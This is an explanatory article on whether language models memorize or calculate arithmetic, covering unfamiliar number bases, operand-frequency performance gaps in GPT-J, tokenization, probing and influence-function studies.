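# Operand frequency and unfamiliar number bases as tests of memorized arithmetic in language models

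## What it means for a model to have memorized arithmetic

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10, the everyday way of writing numbers, and 100 in base 9. The digits and the method of adding them are the same, but in base 9 a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get the base-10 version right almost every time, and researchers disagree about how much they calculate such answers and how much they remember them.

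Two kinds of test are relevant to the disagreement. One compares accuracy on common and rare operands, the numbers an operation acts on, such as 27 or 62. A model that relies on memory should do better with numbers that appeared often in its training text. The other test restates the problem in an unfamiliar base, where memorized base-10 answers don't help. It is easy to conclude too much from either test, because "memorized" can mean several things and the two tests detect different ones.

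### Place value and carrying

In base $b$, the digits run from 0 to $b-1$, and each place is worth $b$ times the place to its right, so the numeral 345 means $3b^2 + 4b + 5$. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so nine is written as 10, meaning one nine and no units.

Addition goes column by column from the right. Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the two digits in column $i$, and $c_i$ for the carry coming into it, with $c_0 = 0$. The digit to write down and the carry to pass on are

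$$s_i = (x_i + y_i + c_i) \bmod b, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor (x_i + y_i + c_i)/b \rfloor,$$

that is, the remainder and the whole part after dividing the column total by the base. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the right-hand column gives 7 + 2, which is nine: write 0, carry 1. The left-hand column gives 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which is nine again: write 0, carry 1. The last carry stands alone in front, and the answer is 100. Conversion confirms it. In base 10 the operands are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, their sum is 81, and 81 is 9², which base 9 writes as 100.

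Someone who adds out of base-10 habit gets 89, which is not a possible numeral in base 9. Many sums would not expose this habit, because the answer is the same in both bases when no column reaches nine. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both. This is true of 1,260 of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit base-9 numerals, about a quarter. A careful tester leaves these pairs out, as Wu, Qiu and colleagues did in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), the main early study of addition in other bases.

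### How a language model answers a sum

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Its developers first train it to predict each next token in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, from the tokens before it. The model answers a question by producing a likely next token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. The text that contains the question is called the prompt. A few-shot prompt also includes some number *k* of solved examples before the arithmetic problem, and a prompt with *k* = 0 is called zero-shot.

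Language models receive numbers as tokens, and how numbers are split into tokens varies considerably. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the older practice, in which an algorithm builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the neighboring pieces of text that occur together most often. This treated numbers inconsistently, so 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. Llama 1 and 2 give every digit its own token, as do the Qwen models covered in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one to three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

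Tokenization changes what adding involves. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 89, or 100, in a single step. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with single-digit tokens faces a different task, because it needs only the next digit. But that model writes from the left, whereas people add from the right. In the base-9 sum above, the leading 1 exists only because a carry ran through both columns, so the model has to account for both before it writes anything. Tokenization can also change the effective base. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) shows that if digits are grouped in threes from the right, 44505 + 9416 is in effect a sum in base 1000, with the "digits" 44 and 505 in one operand and 9 and 416 in the other.

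A model can also write out intermediate reasoning, known as chain of thought, before it answers. This lets it build on its own earlier output, which helps greatly with harder operations. In the tests of *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models did well on addition with or without long reasoning, but without it none scored above 60 percent on multiplication or division, on a scale that gives credit for near misses. With long reasoning, a single calculation could take between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. Any claim that a model can or cannot do arithmetic in some base has to specify whether the model reasoned in writing first.

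### Four ways to a right answer

The simplest kind of memorization is instance recall, in which a model reproduces a sum it saw in training, such as 27 + 62 = 89. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers (90 × 90), so a corpus of hundreds of gigabytes could easily contain most of their sums. Four-digit numbers form 81 million pairs (9,000 × 9,000). Their sums would take up more than a gigabyte, and people would write them all out only to make a list. High accuracy on random four-digit sums is therefore evidence against instance recall, unlike high accuracy on two-digit sums.

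A model may also use memorized sums to answer similar ones it has not seen. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. When they held back random sums for testing, the model got all of them right. When they held back a solid block of 441 sums around 50 + 50, accuracy inside the block dropped sharply, which suggests that the model had been relying on neighboring cases. The same drop appeared when they wrote the whole training set in base 9, so a model can also rely on stored cases in base 9 if it has seen enough of them.

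Hu and colleagues also concede that following a rule takes some memory. To work out 42 + 57 by columns, one must already know that 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 are both 9. They call such facts "unit rules" and count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of them, small enough for a reasonable training set to cover. Base-10 column addition needs 100 single-digit sums and a way to handle the carry. But the 8,100 two-digit sums are also a finite set that a training set could cover, so the definition separates rule-following from memorization only when the operands can get longer.

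Decimal-only rules work on sums the model has never seen, but ten is a fixed part of them. The model carries when a column reaches ten and writes down what is left after subtracting ten. Models' mistakes are some of the best behavioral evidence that they have rules of some kind. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. When the answer was longer than either operand, the model was right only 8.25 percent of the time, but nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the answer's second token begins, wrong. Singh and Strouse interpret this regularity as a sign of an underlying algorithm, and a loose match to remembered problems seems unlikely to produce it.

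In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they asked later models for just the answers to sums of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most errors came from shifting one operand sideways or getting a borderline carry wrong (carrying when a column totals nine, or failing to carry when it totals ten). Together these made up 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. They are the errors of a system doing something like column addition, but they do not show whether it could do the same in a different base.

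A general procedure could work in any base, because only the value of $b$ in the formula above would change. Networks can learn some multi-stage calculations without writing out the steps. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication under standard training but reached 99 percent accuracy after researchers made one addition to the training. They found structures inside the model that store partial products and retrieve them when needed. Retrieving a number computed a moment earlier is part of calculating, not a sign of memorized answers.

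A model can translate the problem by converting the operands to base 10, adding them, and converting the result back. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces written steps in which models solve 66 + 50 in base 7 both by columns and by translation. By columns, 6 + 0 is 6, and 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four over, which gives 146. By translation, 48 + 35 is 83, which is also 146 in base 7. Wu and colleagues compare translation to a musician recalling a melody in its usual key and then transposing it. The method is legitimate, but it has more steps that can go wrong. A two-operand sum takes two conversions, one addition, and one conversion back. A model that gets each of these four steps right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 81 percent of the sums right.

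### What each test can separate

| Way of answering | Rare operands, base 10 | A new base |
|---|---|---|
| Instance recall | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, unless the corpus had many sums in that base |
| Decimal-only rules | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls, except on sums with no carry in either base |
| General procedure | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Translation | Does not arise | Accuracy falls somewhat, through errors in the extra steps |

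The frequency test can distinguish instance recall from decimal-only rules, but not decimal-only rules from a general procedure, since both apply the same steps to 23 as to 24. Changing the base distinguishes those two, but not decimal-only rules from instance recall, because a model that remembers 27 + 62 = 89 and a model that carries at ten give the same wrong answer in base 9. Failure in base 9 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has stored the sums it gets right in base 10, since it may be using a valid method that works only in that base.

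Translating to base 10 and back makes both tests harder to interpret. If the model relies on recall for the base-10 addition, its accuracy on 27 + 62 in base 9 should depend on how common 25 and 56 are, because those are the numbers it adds. Counting occurrences of 27 and 62 would miss this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra translation steps make the unfamiliar version harder, which confounds the comparison, though they add that needing those steps may itself be a sign of over-reliance on the familiar form.

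The predictions in the table also assume that nothing else varies with frequency, which is doubtful. Where 83 is a single token, a model that has seen it less often may represent it less well, and even a sound rule will then give wrong answers. For this sort of reason, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), who introduced the frequency test for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, made no causal claim. They also thought that equal accuracy on common and rare numbers might be necessary for a claim of reasoning but was probably not sufficient. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy in other bases to "narrow, non-transferable procedures", which is closer to decimal-only rules than their title suggests, and they insist that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

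A high score on base-10 addition does not show how a model gets its answers, because recall, decimal-only rules and a general procedure all give 89 for 27 + 62. The same concern applies to psychological tests of language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that a correct answer may come from retrieving similar training examples, without the process the test is supposed to measure.

In June 2026, sanand0's *LLM Mental Math* reported an informal check in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, with operands of up to nine digits. The perfect scores don't show whether the models worked through written steps. Several of the problems, such as 123 × 456 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, are also typical of the examples people make up, so the scores cannot fully rule out even instance recall.

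*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke to language models. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Any finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule. Decimal-only rules and a general procedure are a less contrived example, since they give the same answer to every base-10 sum. Testing in another base distinguishes these two, but by the same argument, success on two-digit sums in base 9 would not establish that a model has learned a fully general rule.

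### Looking inside

Researchers can, however, examine the network as well as its answers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers produced by the layer below. Each layer contains many neurons, units that each output a single number, larger for some inputs than for others. Layers also contain attention heads, which move information between tokens and so bring the operands to the part of the network that produces the answer.

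A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as a digit, from a network's internal activity. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that probes on GPT-2's representation of a number recover its remainder on division by 10 (its last digit in base 10) almost perfectly, but its remainder on division by 9 (its last digit in base 9) no better than chance. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) cautions that the model may not use it.

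To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene on its internal activity. In ablation, they remove or silence part of the network and check which abilities get worse. If base-10 addition collapses and the model's other abilities survive, that part was doing something specific to addition. In activation patching, they copy internal activity from one run into another. For example, they might run a model on 27 + 62 and on 27 + 52, copy one layer's activity from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves from 89 toward 79. If it does, that layer carries information that determines the answer. Patching one place at a time can still miss effects that depend on two places together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) found that in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the expected interaction was more than ten times as visible when both places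 changed at once.

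## Accuracy and the frequency of operands in the training text

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 and checked whether it had already seen the arithmetic problems it got right. The developers tested it on 2,000 random problems of each type. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100 percent of two-digit additions right, 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions. The developers then searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written either with symbols or in words. They found 17 matches for the 2,000 additions and 2 for the 2,000 subtractions, and concluded that GPT-3 could have memorized only "a trivial fraction" of the correct answers. They also noticed that it often failed to carry a 1, which suggested to them that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling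 an answer.

GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the three-digit additions right, so the 17 matches could account for only about 1 percent of its successes. But an exact search misses the same sum in other forms, such as a row of a table or the two operands in reverse order. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) includes a similar search for sums of numbers below 100 in Dolma, an open corpus, and treats the count as a lower bound. The GPT-3 search also covered only three-digit problems, so it didn't test whether recall explains the perfect score on two-digit addition, where recall is much more plausible.

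Razeghi and colleagues raised a different objection, that a model might depend on patterns in its training text much simpler than whole sums, the simplest being how often a single number appears. If GPT-3 did better on problems containing 24 than on those containing 23 because 24 is more common, searching the training text for complete sums would not reveal it.

### Counting numbers in the Pile

GPT-3's training data was not public, so Razeghi and colleagues used three models from EleutherAI, a research group that releases both its models and their training text. The largest, GPT-J-6B, has 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other two were GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. All three were trained on the Pile, 800 gigabytes of English documents from 22 sources. The researchers counted how often each integer of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often two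 numbers, or a number and a unit of time, appeared within five words of each other.

For addition and multiplication, the researchers took first operands below 100 from the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile and paired each with every second operand from 1 to 50, giving 5,000 problems per operation. They chose common numbers because they expected the models to represent those reliably. Even the rarest operands appear millions of times in the Pile, so they are rare only relative to the others. Each question had the form "What is 23 times 18?" and came after 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples. The researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

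They ran eleven tasks. Two were plain addition and multiplication. Two more replaced the operation with the symbol #, so the model had to work out from the solved examples whether to add or multiply. The other seven asked for conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, with 79 to 100 questions each.

### The performance gap

To summarize how accuracy varies with frequency, Razeghi and colleagues defined the performance gap. They sort the items Ω in a task by frequency and subtract the average accuracy on the least frequent tenth from the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth:

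$$\Delta(\Omega) = \mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%}).$$

The result depends on which numbers are counted. $\Delta_1$ uses the count of the first operand alone. It compares the ten most common first operands with the ten least common, each multiplied by (or added to) the same 50 numbers, which gives 500 problems in each group. $\Delta_{1,2}$ uses how often the two operands appear near each other, in either order, and $\Delta_{1,y}$ uses how often the first operand appears near the correct answer $y$. For 23 × 18, the three counts are those of 23, of 23 near 18, and of 23 near 414.

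These are some of the results for GPT-J-6B, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points:

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_{1,2}$ | $\Delta_{1,y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
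| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication as # | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication as # | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition as # | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition as # | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

The gap is very large for multiplication. With two examples, the model got only about a third of all products right, but it must have got at least 77.6 percent right for the ten most common operands and at most 22.4 percent for the ten least common. In one example, GPT-J correctly gave 432 for 24 × 18 but answered 462 for 23 × 18. Averaged over the second operands, its accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. Addition was much more accurate and had a much smaller gap of 16.8 points, but that is still large because column addition works the same way whatever the digits.

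The gap is usually largest when the count includes the answer. This could be because the model has seen 24 near 432 and reproduces the association, but it could also be because the frequent problems have smaller numbers. For $\Delta_1$, common and rare first operands are paired with the same second operands. Sorting by pairs or by answers lets the second operand vary too, so the most frequent tenth can contain many problems in which both numbers are small. Those problems are easier whether or not the model has memorized anything.

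The performance gap also depends heavily on the choice of problems, so a figure for it means little without the range of operands. The published version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), uses values from 0 to 99 for both operands, which makes 10,000 problems per operation. With two examples, GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication was 25.5 percent, with a $\Delta_1$ of 69.2 points. Its accuracy on addition was 80.6 percent, and the gap had grown from 16.8 to 29.2 points. The model and its training text were the same as before.

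### How accuracy limits the gap

Overall accuracy puts a ceiling on the gap. Let $a$ be the accuracy on all questions, $T$ the accuracy on the most frequent tenth and $B$ the accuracy on the least frequent tenth, all as fractions. The right answers in the most frequent tenth contribute $0.1T$ to $a$, so $T$ is at most $a/0.1$. The wrong answers in the least frequent tenth contribute $0.1(1-B)$ to the overall error rate $1-a$, so $1-B$ is at most $(1-a)/0.1$. Since the gap $T-B$ cannot exceed either $T$ or $1-B$,

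$$\Delta \le \frac{\min(a,\ 1-a)}{0.1}.$$

This limit has no effect when accuracy is between 10 and 90 percent, because the formula then allows any gap up to 100 points. The two-example results for plain addition and multiplication are both in that range, so the limit does not explain the difference between them.

When accuracy is below 10 percent, it limits how large the gap can be. Razeghi and colleagues observed that gaps tend to grow as the prompt includes more examples, and took this as a further sign that patterns in the training text guide the model's answers. For multiplication written as #, $\Delta_1$ rose from 14.1 points with two examples to 39.6 with 16. But accuracy also rose, from 3.1 to 11.0 percent, which raised the largest possible gap from 31 points to 100. Relative to accuracy, the gap shrank from about 4.5 times as large to 3.6 times. Plain arithmetic also gives the claim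 little support, because in the published version all three gaps for both addition and multiplication were smaller with 16 examples than with two. The same caution applies to the finding that the smaller GPT-Neo models depended on frequency much less than GPT-J did, since they were less accurate and low accuracy keeps the gap small.

Converting days to hours is an extreme case among the unit conversions. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered one question in a hundred correctly. The gap was 10 points when the researchers counted how often the number, the unit and the answer appeared together, and zero when they left out the answer. Both figures depend entirely on whether that one question fell in the most frequent tenth.

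With more examples, most conversions showed large gaps. For minutes to seconds with 16 examples, accuracy was 58.4 percent, and the gap was 82.7 points when questions were sorted by how often the number and its unit appeared together. For hours to minutes, the figures were 42.8 percent and 80.1 points. Each tenth holds only about eight to ten questions, so these figures are rough, but the gaps are too large and too consistent across tasks to attribute to chance.

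Decades to years was the exception, and it is also the easiest conversion, since the model only has to append a zero:

| Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap, by number and unit | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100 |
| 4 | 96.7 | 2.9 | 33 |
| 8 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 4 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Razeghi and colleagues suggested that the model might have generalized here, but acknowledged that they might have counted the wrong thing. The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence for generalization, because the gap could not have exceeded 4 points with eight examples and could only be zero with 16. The four-example result is better evidence, because the gap was 2.9 points when it could have been as large as 33. The few remaining errors therefore did not cluster on rare numbers.

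Newer models are mostly at this end of the scale. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that Gemma 2 9B got 98.5 percent of simple additions right, OLMo 2 7B 99 percent and Llama 3 8B all of them. By the formula, the largest gaps these models could show on such problems are 15, 10 and zero points respectively, so a tiny frequency gap on two-digit addition would be unremarkable.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tests OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason in writing, on common and rare versions of the same task. The model scored about equally on both, but its scores were again too close to perfect to support a firm conclusion. One task was to decode messages in which each letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. On that task, the model scored higher on the common version when the correct answers were less probable text. Equal scores on easy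 problems may therefore hide an effect of frequency that appears on harder ones.

### Common numbers are small and round

A number's frequency in text varies with its other properties, such as its size and roundness. Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-linguistic regularities in the frequency of number words*, warned psychologists that they often confounded a number's size with its frequency. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, measured how often books in six languages use each number from 1 to 99. Frequency falls roughly as $1/n^2$, and in English size alone accounts for 82 percent of the variance in the logarithm of frequency. Frequency also peaks at round numbers, with smaller peaks at numbers with simple factors, such as 24 and 36.

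Web text follows a similar pattern. Van Hage, Ploeger and Hoeksema (2014), in *Number Frequency on the Web*, found that round numbers clearly predominate in both Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Small numbers were also more common than large ones, at least within the same power of ten. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, fit the same kind of power law to the frequencies of integers up to 10,000 in four pretraining corpora.

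As a result, $\Delta_1$ largely compares problems with small answers to problems with large ones. If frequency followed $1/n^2$ exactly, the ten most common first operands would be 1 to 10 and the ten least common would be 90 to 99. Multiplying 1 to 10 by 1 to 50 never gives an answer above 500, while multiplying 90 to 99 by the same numbers gives a four-digit answer in 399 of 500 cases. With addition, no sum in the common group would reach 100, but 455 of the 500 in the rare group would. The Pile's actual ranking will differ, mainly because round numbers such as 50 move up, but the common group must still have generally smaller answers.

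A gap can therefore appear even if the model has not memorized particular numbers. Suppose a model multiplies digit by digit and gets each single-digit product right 70 percent of the time, whatever the digits. Multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit number takes two such products, so the model gets both right 49 percent of the time. Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four, and the model gets all of them right 24 percent of the time. The difference is 25 points, about the most that any error rate could produce under these assumptions. Mistakes in adding the partial products would widen the gap, and so could the fact that multiplying by 1 or 10 takes almost no calculation. Still, 77.6 points is much more than 25, so size alone seems unlikely to explain the multiplication result.

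The comparison of 23 and 24 supports the same conclusion, since the two are almost equal in size. But they differ in more than frequency. Every multiple of 24 is even, so a model that guesses the last digit has a one-in-five chance of being right, compared with one in ten for multiples of 23. Multiples of 24 are also divisible by 2 and 3, and Pajot and colleagues found that such numbers are more common than others of similar size. The answers, like the operand, are therefore probably more frequent in the training text.

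Some pairs of even numbers are better for separating frequency from size. In the book data, 36 is more common than 34, and 96 is more common than 94, although they are larger. A model should do better on 36 and 96 if accuracy follows frequency, and on 34 and 94 if it follows size. Some of the data for such comparisons is already public. *Snoopy* (Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues, 2022) describes a web tool that plots GPT-J's accuracy on each number against its count in the Pile. A pair like 34 and 36 would still not be perfectly matched, because 36 has simpler factors, but size could not explain higher accuracy on 36.

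Counting tasks offer some evidence that a number's frequency affects accuracy beyond the effect of its size. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted the characters or words in a text. In every condition, accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number was than with how large it was. The frequencies came from a billion words of a public web corpus, so they only approximate those in the models' training text. In a regression that also included the probability of the answer, size still had a clear effect on accuracy in counting characters, but not in counting words.

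Studies of harder problems often do not separate the effect of a number's length from the effect of its rarity. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a benchmark of mathematical word problems, uses a score that adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers in a question. Larger numbers raise the score, but they also have more digits, which the tokenizer may split, and are rarer in training text. If accuracy falls as the score rises, either length or rarity could be responsible.

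### Common numbers have different tokens

Tokenization complicates matters further, though less than it first appears. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use GPT-2's tokenizer, which builds its vocabulary from frequent pieces of text. According to nostalgebraist's *bpe blues +*, the tokenizer gives every one- and two-digit number a single token if a space comes before it. The smallest number it splits is 362, into 3 and 62. Forty-five percent of three-digit numbers have their own token, and round numbers are more likely than others to stay whole. Nearly 96 percent of four-digit numbers take two tokens.

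All the operands in the experiment are below 100, so each takes one token. The sums never exceed 149, or 198 in the published version, so they take one token each too. A difference in the number of tokens therefore cannot explain any of the addition gap, but it may well explain part of the multiplication gap. In the simplified ranking above, at least 471 of the 500 answers in the common group would be single tokens, while most of those in the rare group would need two, and the model would have to predict both correctly. The splits are also erratic. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer divides 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

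A model with this tokenizer does not have to memorize sums such as 54 + 72 = 126, so a frequency test is still needed for two-digit addition. The same post argues that the model must memorize them, because each of the three numbers is a single token and the model never sees the digits that a normal addition method needs. But the model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training, and the embedding for 54 can carry that value into a calculation. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained probe that read the values of numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several open models.

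More frequent numbers are more likely to get their own token, so frequency can affect accuracy through the tokenizer even if the model has memorized no sums. The more regular number tokens that Singh and Strouse describe have largely removed this tokenizer effect in later models. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) treats both tokenization and corpus frequency as confounds that any comparison of numeric answers has to control for. This is a more modest use of the frequency effect than testing for memorization.

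### Recall, recognition and cause

Razeghi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of frequency from instance recall. In the published version, they confirmed that accuracy rises with how often both operands and the answer appear together. They then removed the combinations on which GPT-J's average accuracy was above 85 percent, assuming that the model had most likely memorized them. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on the frequency of single operands and of pairs. They concluded that direct memorization could not fully explain the effect.

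The 85 percent rule is imprecise because it discards problems that the model calculates reliably along with those it has memorized, and keeps any whose memorized answers the model produces only some of the time. Still, the result does not fit well with the simplest explanation of the frequency gap, which is that the model is more accurate on common operands because it has memorized more of their sums. If that were the whole explanation, removing the best-memorized combinations should have weakened the effect considerably.

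Razeghi and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not rule out poor recognition of rare numbers, which would cause errors even if the model's method were sound. They replied first that recognizing numbers is a prerequisite for reasoning about them, so a model that fails at it still lacks numerical reasoning. That may be a fair judgment of the model's overall ability, but it doesn't help establish whether the model has memorized its answers. Their second reply was that even the rarest operands appeared millions of times in training, so the model should know them. Kadlčík and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their probe read most numbers correctly from the models' embeddings, but imprecision in those embeddings still explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. Bringing the embeddings closer to the regular pattern that the probe had found reduced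 those errors. These results come from different models than the frequency experiments used, but they show that a model can represent a familiar number imprecisely and that this affects its answers.

Their suggestion that a performance gap of zero may be necessary, though not sufficient, for reasoning needs a qualification, because frequency follows size so closely. Someone multiplying on paper will make more mistakes with 97 × 48 than with 10 × 48, and so will show a gap while using a general method. A zero gap is a reasonable requirement only if the common and rare problems are equally hard.

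Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, but they recommended methods from causal inference and interventions during training. Later studies have taken similar approaches by tracing answers back to the training data or altering the data.

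## Does frequency cause the accuracy? Tracing and changing the training data

GPT-J is more accurate on 24 than on 23, but this does not show that frequency is the cause, since the two numbers also differ in other ways. Researchers have looked for stronger evidence by counting items more closely related to the task, estimating which documents influenced an answer, and training models on altered text.

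### Better counts

To memorize an answer, a model must have seen it together with the question, so recall should depend on how often the two appear together. For facts, these joint counts are a better predictor than the counts of each term. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studies relations such as a country and its currency, and scores how well a simple linear formula reproduces the link inside the model. The score correlates at 0.82 with how often the two terms appear together, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for how often each appears overall.

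Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, applied the idea to whole tasks. They used the Pythia models, which learned from the Pile, as GPT-J did. The tasks were translation, trivia questions, multiple-choice exam questions and grade-school word problems in mathematics. For each task they collected pairs of phrases with similar meanings, one from a question and one from its answer. For a question phrase $x$ and an answer phrase $y$, they calculated

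$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{C(x, y)}{C(x)},$$

where $C(x, y)$ is how often the two appear in the same document and $C(x)$ is how often $x$ appears at all. They then checked whether the model's own probabilities for the answer phrases followed the same ranking. They call the rank correlation "distributional memorization".

On trivia, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.35, which grew with model size. On exam questions, the correlation was weaker and shrank as the models grew. They found no significant correlation on translation and mathematics, yet translation also improved as the pair counts rose. A model can therefore do better where its corpus has more relevant text without reproducing the corpus's statistics, so the performance gaps that Razeghi and colleagues measured do not necessarily come from recall.

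The mathematics result is weaker than it looks. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the word problems, and the study defines generalization as the opposite of memorization, so even nonsense output would count as generalization. The phrase pairs are also a poor guide to arithmetic, because they match words by meaning and do not track which operands appear together.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) also counts single numbers, but to study calibration. If a prompt describes a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, a well-calibrated model should give "blue" and "red" almost equal probability as the color of the marble drawn. The researchers compared each model's calibration error with the frequency gap between the two numbers, $\log|\mathrm{Freq}(N_1) - \mathrm{Freq}(N_2)|$, using counts from the open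 corpus Dolma.

In all eight base models, which had only been pretrained, a larger gap went with worse calibration on the marble questions, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. Most of the twelve instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow requests, showed a negative correlation instead, although the values ranged from −0.61 to 0.57. The base models' correlations were also negative when the task was to pick a number at random from an interval.

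Number size could produce this reversal on the marble questions without any effect of frequency. Because small numbers are more common, a pair with a large frequency gap, such as 12 and 88, usually also has correct probabilities that are far from even. A model that always puts all its probability on the larger number is off by 12 points for 12 and 88, and by 48 points for 48 and 52. A model that always splits its probability evenly is off by 38 points for the first pair and 2 for the second. Lovering and colleagues found that instruction tuning made answers much more one-sided. The five models they describe as tending to pick the larger number have five of the six most negative correlations. A fair test of frequency must compare pairs with the same ratio.

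Frequency can also affect what a model writes when its calculation fails. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that some digits are much more common than others in the OLMo training corpus, and that the first wrong digit in models' answers is skewed even more strongly. Pruning the neurons associated with this bias corrected some of the errors. A model that defaults to common digits will be right more often when the correct answer contains them, even if it has never seen the problem.

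### Tracing answers to documents

The direct way to learn whether a document affected an answer is to remove it, retrain the model, and see whether the answer becomes less likely. With millions of documents this is impractical, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. They calculate how learning from the document would shift the model's parameters, and then how that shift would change the probability of the answer. If $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $L(x)$ the model's prediction error on document $x$, and $\theta$ the parameters, the influence of $x$ is

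$$I(x) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x).$$

The two gradients $\nabla_\theta$ measure how $f$ and $L(x)$ change as the parameters change. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training error, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. Both models calculated slopes of lines. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger model also solved linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores covered the whole answer.

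The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55 percent of factual questions but only 7.4 percent of mathematical ones, even when they counted answers whose steps appeared in different documents. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. A search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the mathematical answers were not simply missing from the sample.

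The influential documents had the method in common. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced one question tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers. For slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating the slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedures rather than retrieve answers.

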